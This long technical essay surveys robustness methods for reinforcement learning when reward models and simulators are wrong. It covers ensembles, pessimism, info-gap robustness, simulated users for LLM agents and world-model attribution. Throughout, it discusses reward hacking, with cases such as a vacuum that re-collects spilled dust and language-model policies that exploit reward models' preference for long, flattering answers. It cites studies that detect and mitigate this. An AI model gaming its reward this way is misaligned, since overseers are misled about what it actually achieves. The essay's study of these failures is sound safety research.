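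Their paper also shows that probability theory doesn't require pessimism. If the developer treats the reward as unknown and takes the standard Bayesian average over it, the result is the same formula without the two minus signs. The rewards 1 and 3 then give 2.43 at b = 1, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. The choice between this value and the pessimistic 1.57 depends on whether the developer expects training to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The optimizer's curse is a good reason to expect that.

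### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble detects an error only if its members make different errors. Suppose all five reward models overrate long responses by 2 points. The mean and the minimum both rise by 2, and the variance doesn't change. The effective reward also rises by 2, whatever the value of b, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the result. No rule that uses only the members' scores can detect the problem, because the scores would be the same if long responses really were 2 points better.

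The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors. They usually learn from the same comparisons, so if the annotators favored long answers, every model learns to score long answers highly. They often start from the same pretrained language model. Each also gives a single score, which can't fully represent annotators who want different things. Training the models from different random starting points changes none of this, so they can still agree on a wrong score.

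Adding models to the ensemble has limited value for the same reason. If half the variance of each model's error is shared by all of them, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and averaging a thousand leaves just over 50%. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models in an ensemble can share failure modes, and that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is too small or its models are too alike.

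The variance also has to be large where the errors are large. The usual way of training reward models makes this less likely, because it records only which response won. A pair on which annotators split 51 to 49 can get the same label as one on which they split 99 to 1. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on the strength of the preference instead, with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much this would help.

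### Recent experiments with pessimism

The largest reported effect comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026). The method gives a reward less weight when an ensemble's value estimates for an action differ, or when annotators disagree about how good the action is. Singha reports that, in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, it had up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than nine other methods, and almost no safety violations even when 10% to 30% noise was added to the annotations.

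There are reasons to discount that figure. It is the best result, not the average, and it comes from only three annotators, all simulated. The method also assumes that the expected reward error is limited by a quantity that rises with the measured disagreement. A shared error breaks this assumption, since it can be large where disagreement is zero. The noise tests provide little evidence about shared errors, because the method can detect the errors that noisy annotations cause.

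Liu, Sun and Zheng's language-model experiment included an ensemble that averaged five reward models with 70 million parameters each, trained from different random starting points. The resulting policy's true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case return was lower than the maximin policy's. They conclude that ensembles alone aren't enough. But they used the mean rule, which isn't pessimistic, and didn't test the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. The models were also very small by current standards, and the "true" reward was itself a learned model.

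Another approach, which doesn't need an ensemble, is to penalize unusual responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps to predict people's preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that hacked the reward were consistently far from the reference policy's responses in this compressed form. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with this distance, and prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with the new reward model won more comparisons than those trained with a standard one, and adding the penalty raised their win rate further.

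Miao and colleagues also use the distance to decide when to stop training. They flag a response if fewer than 1% of the reference policy's responses would be expected to lie as far out, and stop early if the share of flagged responses rises. This could catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, as long as exploiting it makes the responses look unusual. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that are a little too long and flattering, the policy may exploit that without producing any outliers. The method might also flag a good new kind of answer.

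Pessimism can also be applied after training. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. With a larger N, the reward model is more likely to pick a response that it overrates. One remedy is to favor responses that the language model would normally write. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, so an unusual response can still be picked if its score is reliable.

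### Combining an ensemble with a correlation bound

The methods based on correlation don't need the reward models to disagree. An error that all five models share still lowers the correlation r between their average score and the true reward, and the bound accounts for that error if the developer has the right value of r. To measure r, the developer needs some judgments of the true reward that don't come from the same flawed source.

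Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using a better reward model as the proxy in their method, and their bound can be used to estimate roughly how much an ensemble could help. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, and each model adds a shared error and an individual error, both with a variance of 0.25 and unrelated to the true reward or each other. One model then has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Averaging five models raises the correlation to 0.88, and averaging infinitely many raises it to 0.89. For a policy with m = 2 and X = 10, the guaranteed gain is 0.22 with one model and 0.58 with five, and it cannot exceed 0.69 however many models are added. Raising it further would require reducing the shared error, for example by collecting comparisons from different annotators.

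## What changes when simulator and reward are both wrong?

The bounds on reward errors depend on how often a policy visits each state, and a developer who trains in a simulator counts those visits in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong too, the counts are wrong, and the real robot may spend much of its time in situations where nobody has checked the reward model.

### Splitting the gap

The gap between a policy's real and estimated returns has a reward part and a dynamics part. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give an exact formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, it becomes

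real return − estimated return = sum over real visits of (reward error + g × next-state error).

The reward error is the true reward minus the reward model's score. The next-state error is the developer's average estimated value for the next states that really occur, minus the average for those the simulator predicts. How much each reward error counts depends on the real visits, which a developer with a wrong simulator doesn't know.

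Suppose that in the simulator, the vacuum picks up new dirt at every step and gets a reward of 1 each time. On a real floor, it spends a tenth of its steps stuck at the edge of a rug, pulling out fibres. The reward model counts whatever enters the bin, so it gives these steps 1 as well, but their true reward is 0. The table shows the average reward per step.

| | Reward model's score | True reward |
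|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| In reality | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The developer estimates a score of 1.0, but the true score is 0.9. Correcting only the reward model leaves the estimate at 1.0, because the simulated robot never gets stuck. Correcting only the simulator also leaves it at 1.0, because the reward model still counts the fibres as dirt. A developer who tried each correction on its own would see no change in the score and might conclude that both models were good enough.

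The split of the loss between the two models is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on which one the developer corrects first. If the developer corrects the simulator first, the score drops only after the reward model is corrected too, so the whole loss seems to come from the reward model. Reversing the order makes it seem to come from the simulator. The formula uses the first order.

### A joint bound

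Dann and colleagues bound both errors together. For each pair of state and action, they define

joint error = size of reward error + λ × distance between real and simulated next states.

The weight λ depends on the measure of distance. For total variation, with rewards between 0 and 1, λ is g/(1 − g). The value gap is then at most the average joint error over the policy's visits, divided by 1 − g. When g is 0.99, λ is 99, because the robot can lose all its later rewards after a wrong transition. An average reward error of 0.01 adds 1 point to the bound and an average transition error of 0.001 adds 9.9, so the bound is 10.9 out of 100.

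Transition errors carry less weight in short tasks. In a similar undiscounted bound from Zhu and colleagues, a transition error counts 4.5 times as much as a reward error of the same size over 10 steps, and 9.5 times as much over 20.

The average has to cover the states the policy actually visits. If the developer's data never include the edge of the rug, the data put no limit on either error there. Developers can adapt Dann and colleagues' method of searching for simulator errors to look for joint errors instead, but they need more than a robot's own records. The robot can record that it got stuck, but a person may have to judge that the fibres weren't dirt. Dann and colleagues point out that in training from human preferences, the reward error is unknown and developers need human feedback to find it.

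### Why one robustness number needs an exchange rate

The weight λ converts a transition error into the largest loss it could cause. Info-gap robustness needs a different conversion because a single radius limits both errors. The developer must decide how large a reward error is equivalent to a given simulator error.

Let x be the simulator error and y the reward error, each in its own unit. Policy P returns 100 − 20x − 5y and policy Q returns 100 − 5x − 20y. The required return is at least 60, so each policy can lose up to 40 points.

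| Error radii | Robustness of P | Robustness of Q | More robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.6 | 1.6 | Equal |
| Reward radius doubled | 1.33 | 0.89 | P |
| Simulator radius doubled | 0.89 | 1.33 | Q |

If the simulator radius is h and the reward radius is 2h, for example, P can lose 20h + 10h = 30h, while Q can lose 5h + 40h = 45h. For any requirement below 100, P is more robust whenever the reward radius is larger than the simulator radius.

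To set the ratio between the two radii, the developer needs to know how large each kind of error tends to be, which somebody must have measured on real tasks. If earlier simulators were typically wrong by 0.2 units and earlier reward models by 0.4, a reward radius twice the simulator radius would be reasonable. The units don't provide a natural ratio. If x is extra wheel slip and y is measured in standard deviations of the reward, "equal radii" changes meaning when the developer writes slip as a percentage instead of a fraction. Dann and colleagues' λ doesn't provide one either, because it describes how much harm an error can do, and the returns of P and Q already include that harm.

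### Reporting the whole boundary

A developer can avoid choosing an exchange rate by reporting every pair of errors that a policy tolerates. P meets the requirement as long as 20x + 5y is at most 40. The boundary of P's tolerated pairs is a straight line from a simulator error of 2 to a reward error of 8. Q's boundary runs from a simulator error of 8 to a reward error of 2. The lines cross where both errors are 1.6, so each policy tolerates some pairs that the other doesn't, and the comparison doesn't rank them.

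Suppose policy M returns 90 − 20x − 5y. Its boundary runs from x = 1.5 to y = 6 and lies entirely inside P's, so P is more robust than M at every exchange rate. M and Q remain unranked because their boundaries cross.

The boundaries can still help a developer decide what to measure. If tests show that the simulator error is at most 1, P is more robust, because it tolerates a reward error of 4 and Q only 1.75. If tests instead show that the reward error is at most 1, Q is more robust, because it tolerates a simulator error of 4 and P only 1.75.

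Drawing straight boundaries assumes that the two losses add up, which they didn't at the edge of the rug. If the return of P also falls by 10 times the product of the two errors, P still tolerates a simulator error of 2 or a reward error of 8 on its own, but its robustness with equal radii drops from 1.6 to 1.11. The developer has to test the errors together to discover this.

### Simulated users and automatic graders

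Customer-service agents built on language models can suffer from both errors, because developers often train or test them with an automatic grader and a second language model that plays the customer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the transition probabilities, since the user's reply determines the next state of the conversation. A simulated customer who is too helpful is therefore a simulator error, while a grader that passes bad conversations is a reward error.

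Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured errors in both the simulator and the reward. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to change flight bookings and shop orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customers and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give more details at once and complain less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people.

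The benchmark's grader checks whether the final database matches an expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, compared with 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The grader's result was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a customer would be satisfied.

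If "successful" means the same in both figures, people judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the grader's 63.6%. But they disagreed with the grader on nearly half of the conversations. These disagreements mostly cancel out in the average, but that doesn't help in training, because the agent learns from the reward for each conversation. With a correlation this close to zero, the correlation-based bounds on reward errors couldn't guarantee that any new policy was an improvement.

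For the simulated user with the highest success rate, these figures let us roughly divide the gap into simulator error and grader error. Replacing the simulated user with people lowers measured success by 14 points, and then replacing the grader with people's judgments raises it by about 5. The original estimate is about 10 points too high because the two errors partly cancel.

People's judgments aren't the true reward either, because a customer sees what the agent writes but may not see what it changes in the database. The participants were also playing assigned roles, and this version of the benchmark has known faults in its tasks and grading.

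In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with them.

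Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task only five times to measure its difficulty, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing all five times. Luck is less likely to explain the gap on the 60% tasks. The agent averaged about 68% with the same simulated user over all retail tasks, so repeating the simulated runs would more likely raise that 60% than lower it.

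The gap also varied between groups of users. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with these groups were 50.6% and 39.4%, respectively. A developer who sets one error radius for all users may therefore set it too small for some.

### Does training with different simulated users help?

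Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, using the same automatic judges as the reward. The assistant trained with a language model role-playing the user earned higher rewards in training. But in a study with 283 people, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (margin of error 4.2 points). When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages, the trained assistant won 58.1% (margin of error 3.8 points). Since only the simulated user differed, it caused the difference in results.

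Fine-tuning on human data doesn't always produce a realistic simulated user, though. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, whose training method Suh and colleagues had followed, resembled real customers less than most general-purpose models did. The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions rather than to greater realism.

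Another option is to make the simulated users more varied, similar to domain randomisation. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulated customers whose sentences sometimes failed to reach the agent. An agent trained with complete replies succeeded on 53.9% of τ²-bench retail tasks, but only 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being lost. An agent trained with the same losses did no better, scoring 39.2%. Varying the loss rate during training brought no gain beyond the normal variation between runs. On a different benchmark, ToolWOZ, a prompt made agents ask for information five times as often after a loss, but their success rate barely changed.

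Bao and colleagues had more success with a different way of assigning credit. The usual method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a good question is penalized if the conversation later fails for another reason. In their method, the agent writes down what the task needs and what is missing, and training compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. With the smaller of their two models, this raised success on ToolWOZ from 72% to 76.8% when sentences were lost. The gain is uncertain, because three runs of the same setting elsewhere in the paper differed by up to 6.1 points. All the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between simulated users and real people.

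### Was it the agent or its world model?

Some agents also use a learned simulator while they work. Such a *world model* predicts what a tool will do before the agent calls it. When the agent fails, the developer needs to know whether to improve the agent or the world model. Zhu and colleagues split the lost return into two parts:

- *The agent's part* is the best possible return minus the return the agent would get with a perfect world model.
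- *The world model's part* is the return the agent would get with a perfect world model minus its actual return. This can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes leads to a better action by accident.

They prove that watching failures can't always separate the two parts. In a version of their example, an agent can book a trip with any of three tools, and a successful booking is worth 100. The agent considers only tools 1 and 2. Its world model predicts that every tool will fail, so it defaults to tool 1, which never works. Tool 3 always works.

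If tool 2 works 70% of the time, a perfect world model would have raised the agent's average return to 70. The world model's part is 70, and the agent's, for ignoring tool 3, is 30. If tool 2 works only 10% of the time, the parts are 10 and 90. The developer sees the same failures of tool 1 in both cases, however long the agent runs. An estimate of 50 for each part could be wrong by as much as 50, and no analysis of these records can guarantee a smaller error.

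The developer can find the answer by trying tool 2. After 100 trials, the standard error of its success rate would be at most 5 percentage points. This is harder in larger problems, because the developer must work out what the agent would have done with a perfect world model. In 400 pairs of small artificial problems, targeted trials raised the accuracy of attribution from 50% to 100%. Zhu and colleagues built each pair to produce identical records, so the result confirms the proof but doesn't show how often real failures are ambiguous.

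They therefore also propose a rule that doesn't require the developer to assign blame. The agent changes its planned action only if

predicted gain − bound on world-model error − sampling error > 0.

The agent makes a change with a predicted gain of 8 points if the world-model error is at most 5 points and the sampling error is at most 1. If the world-model error could be 9 points, the developer first collects more evidence about the world model.

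This rule also avoids the exchange-rate problem, because it measures reward and transition errors together, in points of return. The developer sets the bound by comparing predicted and real gains on earlier decisions. This guarantees that the chance of a proposed change passing the test without being an improvement is below a level the developer chooses, but only if new decisions resemble the earlier ones.

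On BFCL v4, a benchmark for calling software tools, two agents did far worse when they always accepted a world model's suggested changes than when they had no world model. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 69.1% of the time without a world model, 22.5% when it always accepted the changes, and 78.1% when it used the rule. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, the figures were 76.4%, 21.9% and 79.4%. The tests scored the agents' tool calls but didn't compare the world model's predictions with real tools' responses, so they give no figure for simulated tools comparable to the 14-point gap for simulated users.

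## Can robustness guide training when the size of the error is unknown?

Most of these methods need an estimate of how wrong the models might be. Maximin needs an error radius, the methods for correlated rewards need r, and the rule for accepting a world model's advice needs a bound in points of return. Info-gap robustness instead needs a performance requirement, which a developer may know better. But Ben-Haim designed it for comparing options, and it is harder to use for training a neural network.

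### Fixing the radius or fixing the requirement

A developer can fix the radius and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return (maximin), or fix the required return and look for the policy that meets it over the largest radius (info-gap). The two searches often find the same policies. Suppose policy A returns 100 − 40u and policy B returns 80 − 10u, where u is the slip error. At a radius of 0.5, maximin picks A, which guarantees 80. With a requirement of 80, info-gap also picks A, which has a robustness of 0.5. At a radius of 1, maximin picks B, which guarantees 70, and info-gap also picks B when the requirement is 70. Both policies return about 73.3 at a slip error of about 0.67, so maximin switches from A to B when the radius rises above 0.67, and info-gap switches when the requirement falls below 73.3.

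Let V(h) be the best worst-case return that any policy achieves at radius h. The two searches find the same policies if V(h) always falls as h grows and each policy's worst-case return changes without jumps. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose policy P is the maximin choice at radius h and guarantees R there. If another policy still guaranteed R at a larger radius, V would not have fallen between the two radii. So no policy is more robust than P at requirement R.
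- Suppose P has the greatest robustness at requirement R, with radius h. If another policy guaranteed more than R at radius h, it would still guarantee R at a slightly larger radius, and so would be more robust than P. So P is the maximin choice at radius h.

The searches can differ when V levels off. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, both actions guarantee 20 when the breakdown probability can be as high as about 0.0105, so maximin ranks them equally at that radius. With a requirement of 20, info-gap selects the safe action because it earns 20 whatever the breakdown probability is.

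Robustness and maximin can also rank policies differently when returns change abruptly. Suppose every policy crashes once the slip error passes 1, but up to that point one policy guarantees a return of 90 and another guarantees 71. If the required return is 70, the two are equally robust, but maximin ranks the first higher at any radius below 1. A developer can break such ties by comparing worst-case returns.

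With info-gap, the developer therefore chooses a requirement instead of a radius. The developer still has to supply the nominal model and the shape of the uncertainty sets, and either can change the ranking. A requirement also implies a radius, which is worth checking against the errors seen so far. A developer who needs 65 and has only A and B will choose B, which tolerates an error of 1.5. But if slip errors have never exceeded 0.3, B gives far more protection than the robot needs, and at a radius of 0.3 A would guarantee 88 while B would guarantee 77.

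### Robustness as a training signal

Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction raises its score. At the start, a policy usually misses the required return even under the nominal model, so its robustness is zero and stays zero after small changes to the weights. If the required return is 65, policies that return 10 and 60 both score zero, so the score gives no direction for changing the weights. The worst-case return at a fixed radius doesn't have this problem.

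A developer can get past this stage by training on the nominal return until the policy meets the requirement. After that, the small change to the weights that most improves worst-case return at the policy's current robustness radius also most improves robustness. If a small change raises that return by d points, and worst-case return falls by s points for each extra unit of radius, then robustness rises by about d/s, and s is the same for every small change to a given policy. A 4-point gain in worst-case return raises A's robustness by 0.1 and B's by 0.4.

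Training for robustness is therefore much like maximin training with a radius that grows as the policy improves. Automatic domain randomisation does something similar, but it doesn't search for the worst combination of settings.

Searching for the worst case takes many simulation runs. Suppose a developer finds the robustness radius in ten bisection steps, tries 50 models at each radius, and runs the policy 100 times in each model. Scoring one policy then takes 50,000 runs, and scoring it after each of 10,000 updates takes 500 million. Maximin at a fixed radius needs a tenth as many. Training against a learned adversary avoids most of the search but may miss the worst model.

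Noise in the return estimates also lowers measured robustness. If 50 models give the same true return and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate will be about 4.5 points too low on average. That would reduce B's measured robustness by 0.45 and A's by only 0.11, because B's curve is flatter. Running the policy again in the model that looked worst removes this bias, but the estimate of the worst-case return can still be too high if the search missed the worst model.

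### Training several policies and choosing one

A more practical approach is to train with maximin and use info-gap only to choose between the finished policies:

1. Train a policy at each of several radii.
2. Compute the worst-case return of every policy as the error grows, using errors that played no part in training.
3. Choose the policy with the greatest robustness at the requirement.
4. Test that policy in new real trials.

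Suppose training at radii of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 produces policies that return 100 − 40u, 95 − 25u, 88 − 15u and 80 − 10u, respectively. The first policy is A and the last is B. The table gives each policy's robustness, assuming for simplicity that the new errors have the same effect as slip.

| Requirement | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
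| 50 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 2.53 | 3.00 | Trained at 2 |
| 65 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.50 | Trained at 1 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0 | Trained at 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Trained at 0 |

The training radius doesn't have to equal the real error, because it is used here to produce a range of candidates. For example, the policy trained at a radius of 1 tolerates an error of 1.53 at a requirement of 65. If the radius doubles each time, 11 training runs are enough to go from 0.01 to about 10.

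The choice of new errors matters more, because a policy trained on slip may tolerate only slip. The developer should also test it with motor delays, raised door sills or a simulator that another team built. If the policies rank differently under different kinds of error, the developer has to decide which kind is more likely or more harmful.

Choosing the policy with the highest score also brings back the optimizer's curse. With four equally good policies, the highest score is about one standard error too high on average, so the last step needs new trials.

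### What real trials can establish

If a policy fails each independent trial with probability p, it succeeds in all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 4.9% when p = 1% and n = 300, which is why, as stated earlier, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate at this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 470 trials in total for the same 1% bound.

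A developer who tests more policies also needs to run more trials of each one. Suppose a developer tests ten policies, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and accepts any that completes 300 trials without failing. There is about a 40% chance that at least one is accepted. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer needs to run about 530 trials of each policy.

The trials must also be independent. If 300 trials take place in ten houses, and the robot's success depends mainly on the house, the developer has in effect tested only ten cases. If the robot never fails in those ten houses, the developer can conclude only that at most about 26% of houses cause trouble. As before, the result holds only for houses like those tested.

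A developer can also set the radius from real measurements. If the developer measures slip on 59 randomly chosen floors, there is a 95% chance that the largest error exceeds the errors on at least 95% of similar floors. That largest error is a defensible radius for a robot that will work on such floors. The method works only for quantities the developer has thought to measure.

### Choosing r from the worst case

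Measuring a reward error is harder, because nobody observes the true reward directly. When Liu, Sun and Zheng searched for the correlation r to use in their maximin method, they scored each policy by its worst-case return at the same r they had used to train it.

However, changing r also changes the test. For the earlier policy with m = 2 and X = 10, the guaranteed gain over the reference policy is −1.44 at r = 0.4 and +0.73 at r = 0.9. The gain is higher at r = 0.9 only because the imagined adversary has less freedom to choose a bad reward.

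If training were perfect, this search would never favour a lower r over a higher one. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of 0 at every r, so the best policy's guaranteed gain is always at least 0. A policy that loses proxy reward has a negative guaranteed gain, so the best policy can't be one that does. For a policy that doesn't lose proxy reward, the guaranteed gain never falls as r rises. The best achievable guaranteed gain is therefore highest at r = 1, where the method becomes ordinary training on the proxy, with no protection.

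The search nevertheless chose r = 0.3 for the traffic problem, which suggests that training was far from perfect. When Liu, Sun and Zheng scored traffic policies at r = 0.9, the policy trained at 0.3 got −22 and the one trained at 0.9 got about −9,330, although perfect training at 0.9 would have produced the best policy for 0.9. All 36 maximin policies in their published searches also have negative worst-case returns, though a policy could score 0 by copying the reference policy. Errors in estimating how often a policy visits each state may explain part of this.

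The search still worked fairly well. The table compares the true returns of the policies it favoured with the best true returns among the nine values of r. The glucose figures are in thousands.

| Problem | Reference policy | Policy with the best worst case | Policy with the best true return | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 (r = 0.3) | −733 (r = 0.4) | 2 of 9 |
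| Pandemic | −12.0 | −11.0 (r = 0.7) | −11.0 (r = 0.7) | 3 of 9 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −48.2 (r = 0.9) | −33.3 (r = 0.8) | 3 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 7.79 (r = 0.2) | 8.24 (r = 0.4) | 5 of 9 |

In each problem the search favoured the best or second-best policy without using the true reward, probably because the worst-case return falls sharply when a policy strays far from the reference policy, which rules out training runs that went wrong. Ruling them out is useful, but it isn't evidence about the real correlation. For glucose, the search selected the highest value tried, and might have selected a higher one if the range had included it. For the tomato problem, Liu, Sun and Zheng report using 0.4, although the best worst-case return in their results is at 0.2.

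They also suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 did well in the traffic and tomato problems. But in the other two problems, pandemic and glucose, policies trained at 0.3 and 0.4 earned less true reward than the reference policy.

### Measuring r

Liu, Sun and Zheng also describe a better option, in which people judge the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's steps. The developer can then calculate the sample correlation and a confidence interval for it, using a standard formula called Fisher's z-transformation. For a sample correlation of 0.83, the interval is 0.76 to 0.88 with 100 judgments and 0.81 to 0.85 with 1,000. A cautious developer would train with the lower end of the interval.

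The formula assumes that the data are roughly normal, and reward hacking can badly violate that assumption. In the vacuum example, the proxy and true rewards agree except when the robot tips out dust and picks it up again, which the reference policy does on 1% of steps. A random sample of 100 steps has a 37% chance of including none of these. The sample correlation would then be exactly 1, and a developer who trusted it would remove all protection against this behaviour. It would be safer to judge more of the rare steps with high proxy rewards, then weight them by how often they really occur.

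Liu, Sun and Zheng propose minimax regret as another solution, but leave it to future work. At each r, a policy's regret is its shortfall from the best worst-case return for that same r, so a milder test no longer makes a policy look better. If the choice is between a bold policy (m = 2, X = 10) and a modest one (m = 1, X = 1), and r lies between 0.4 and 1, the bold policy's largest regret is about 1.8, at r = 0.4, and the modest policy's is 1, at r = 1. The modest policy is therefore the minimax-regret choice. If r is at least 0.9, the bold policy's largest regret falls to about 0.17, and it becomes the choice instead. The developer still needs a range for r, but not an exact value.

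### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Developers can also infer a reward from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a robot might watch its owner clean and work out which rooms matter most. The algorithm needs a model of how people's behaviour follows from what they want. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often, and a "temperature" parameter controls how consistently they do so.

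Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when this model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that several tiny errors can have large effects:

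- *Discount factor:* if the algorithm assumes a slightly wrong discount factor for the person, it can't guarantee any distance below 0.5.
- *Transition probabilities:* the same is true if the algorithm's transition probabilities are slightly wrong.
- *Observed behaviour:* if the observed frequencies of the person's actions are slightly wrong, the algorithm can't guarantee any distance below 1, so the inferred reward could rank policies almost in reverse.

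These results cover a wide class of behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality. However, an error in the temperature does no harm, because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly.

A small error in the discount factor can change the behaviour that an inferred reward favours. Suppose the inferred reward includes a bonus of 9,800 for entering the kitchen, a penalty of 200 for each further step there, and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.98, these amounts cancel exactly, however long the robot stays. If it stays forever, for instance, the discounted penalties add up to 9,800, which equals the bonus. An algorithm that assumes 0.98 can therefore add these amounts to its inferred reward without fitting the person's behaviour any worse. But if the true discount factor is 0.99, the penalties for staying forever add up to 19,800, so settling in the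 kitchen loses 10,000 points and the robot would avoid it for no good reason.

These are worst cases, and an algorithm biased towards small, simple rewards would be unlikely to produce such large amounts. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the set still contains the true reward. The result about observed behaviour is also less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who chooses one room 50.1% of the time and another 49.9% is almost indifferent, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference, and the measure treats this reversal as the largest possible error.

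The results still matter for choosing a radius. A developer can't assume that the inferred reward is nearly right just because the model of human behaviour is. The algorithm also needs transition probabilities, so an error in the simulator can corrupt the reward, and the two errors may not be independent.

### The paradox of optimal learning

Measuring errors takes time and money, and the best way to measure them may depend on how large they are. In *Paradox of Optimal Learning*, Ben-Haim and Cogan compare this to exploring a cave of unknown depth. The explorers want to carry as little food as possible, but they can't know how much they need until they reach the bottom. Ben-Haim and Cogan call a procedure *reflexive* when it depends on what it is meant to discover. Their paradox is that most reflexive procedures can't be optimised in advance.

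Let k be the unknown fact, and let the effort depend on both k and the plan. If the plan that takes the least effort depends on k, nobody can identify the best plan before learning k. The paradox disappears if the same plan takes the least effort for every possible k.

Suppose a developer can test the vacuum in an office or in customers' homes. Office testing takes 10 hours, plus 40 hours of later repairs for each unit of simulator error. Home testing takes 30 hours, plus 10 hours of repairs per unit. Office testing takes less total time if the error is below two thirds of a unit, but the developer doesn't know the error, which is the reason for testing.

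Ben-Haim and Cogan propose setting a limit on effort and choosing the plan that stays within it for the widest range of errors. With a limit of 50 hours, office testing tolerates an error of 1 and home testing an error of 2, so the developer should test in homes. With a limit of 35 hours, office testing tolerates 0.63 and home testing 0.5, so the office is the better choice. They acknowledge that the paradox remains, but the developer can decide before knowing the error.

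This approach can also help a developer decide when to stop testing. In one example, an engineer approximates a design's performance from a few exact but computationally intensive calculations. Robustness rose substantially from 4 calculations to 8, less from 8 to 12, and hardly at all from 12 to 20. Extra calculations didn't always help, especially when robustness was low.

The answer still depends on an initial estimate, because the uncertainty sets need a centre. Ben-Haim and Cogan reply that this matters less when robustness is large. Their reply is reasonable for judging a single policy, but a poor estimate can still put two policies in the wrong order, as it did with C and D in the dispute with Sniedovich.

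Some reflexive problems have a good solution that requires hardly any estimation. The explorers can turn back whenever half their food is gone and double the amount for each new attempt. This isn't optimal for any particular cave, but if they start with no more food than they need, they will carry less than four times the minimum in total. A developer can increase the number of trials or the training radius in the same way.

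### Has anyone trained an agent this way?

Most uses of info-gap involve optimising a known model, and energy scheduling is a typical case. Yuan, Mu and Liu (2025, *Optimal operation of a microgrid with risk-averse information gap decision theory*) planned the operation of a microgrid, a small local electricity network with its own wind turbines, solar panels and storage. They report that their plan stayed economically feasible with 34.4% less renewable generation, though profit fell by 40% under extreme uncertainty. They checked the plan in 1,000 random simulations, drawing sunlight, wind and temperature from standard probability distributions. These simulations test the plan against bad weather but not against errors in the model of the network.

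The closest case to reinforcement learning is a study of drones, *Robust satisficing decision making for unmanned aerial vehicle complex missions*. Ji, Niu and Shen (2016) built an info-gap Markov decision process and looked for the policy that tolerates the most uncertainty while meeting the mission's requirements. They wrote the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "visit one site before another and never enter a third". Their method starts from an explicit model of the drone and its mission, whereas a camera robot's network has to learn from simulated runs.

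Pei's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning For Robust Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2021), combines reinforcement learning with the family of methods that includes Robust Decision Making. Ronald Ortner writes in a research proposal that reinforcement learning researchers have hardly considered satisficing seriously. Ruan and colleagues' robust satisficing method uses a target return, but it limits the size of the shortfall instead of maximising a radius, and it computes the policy from an explicit nominal model.

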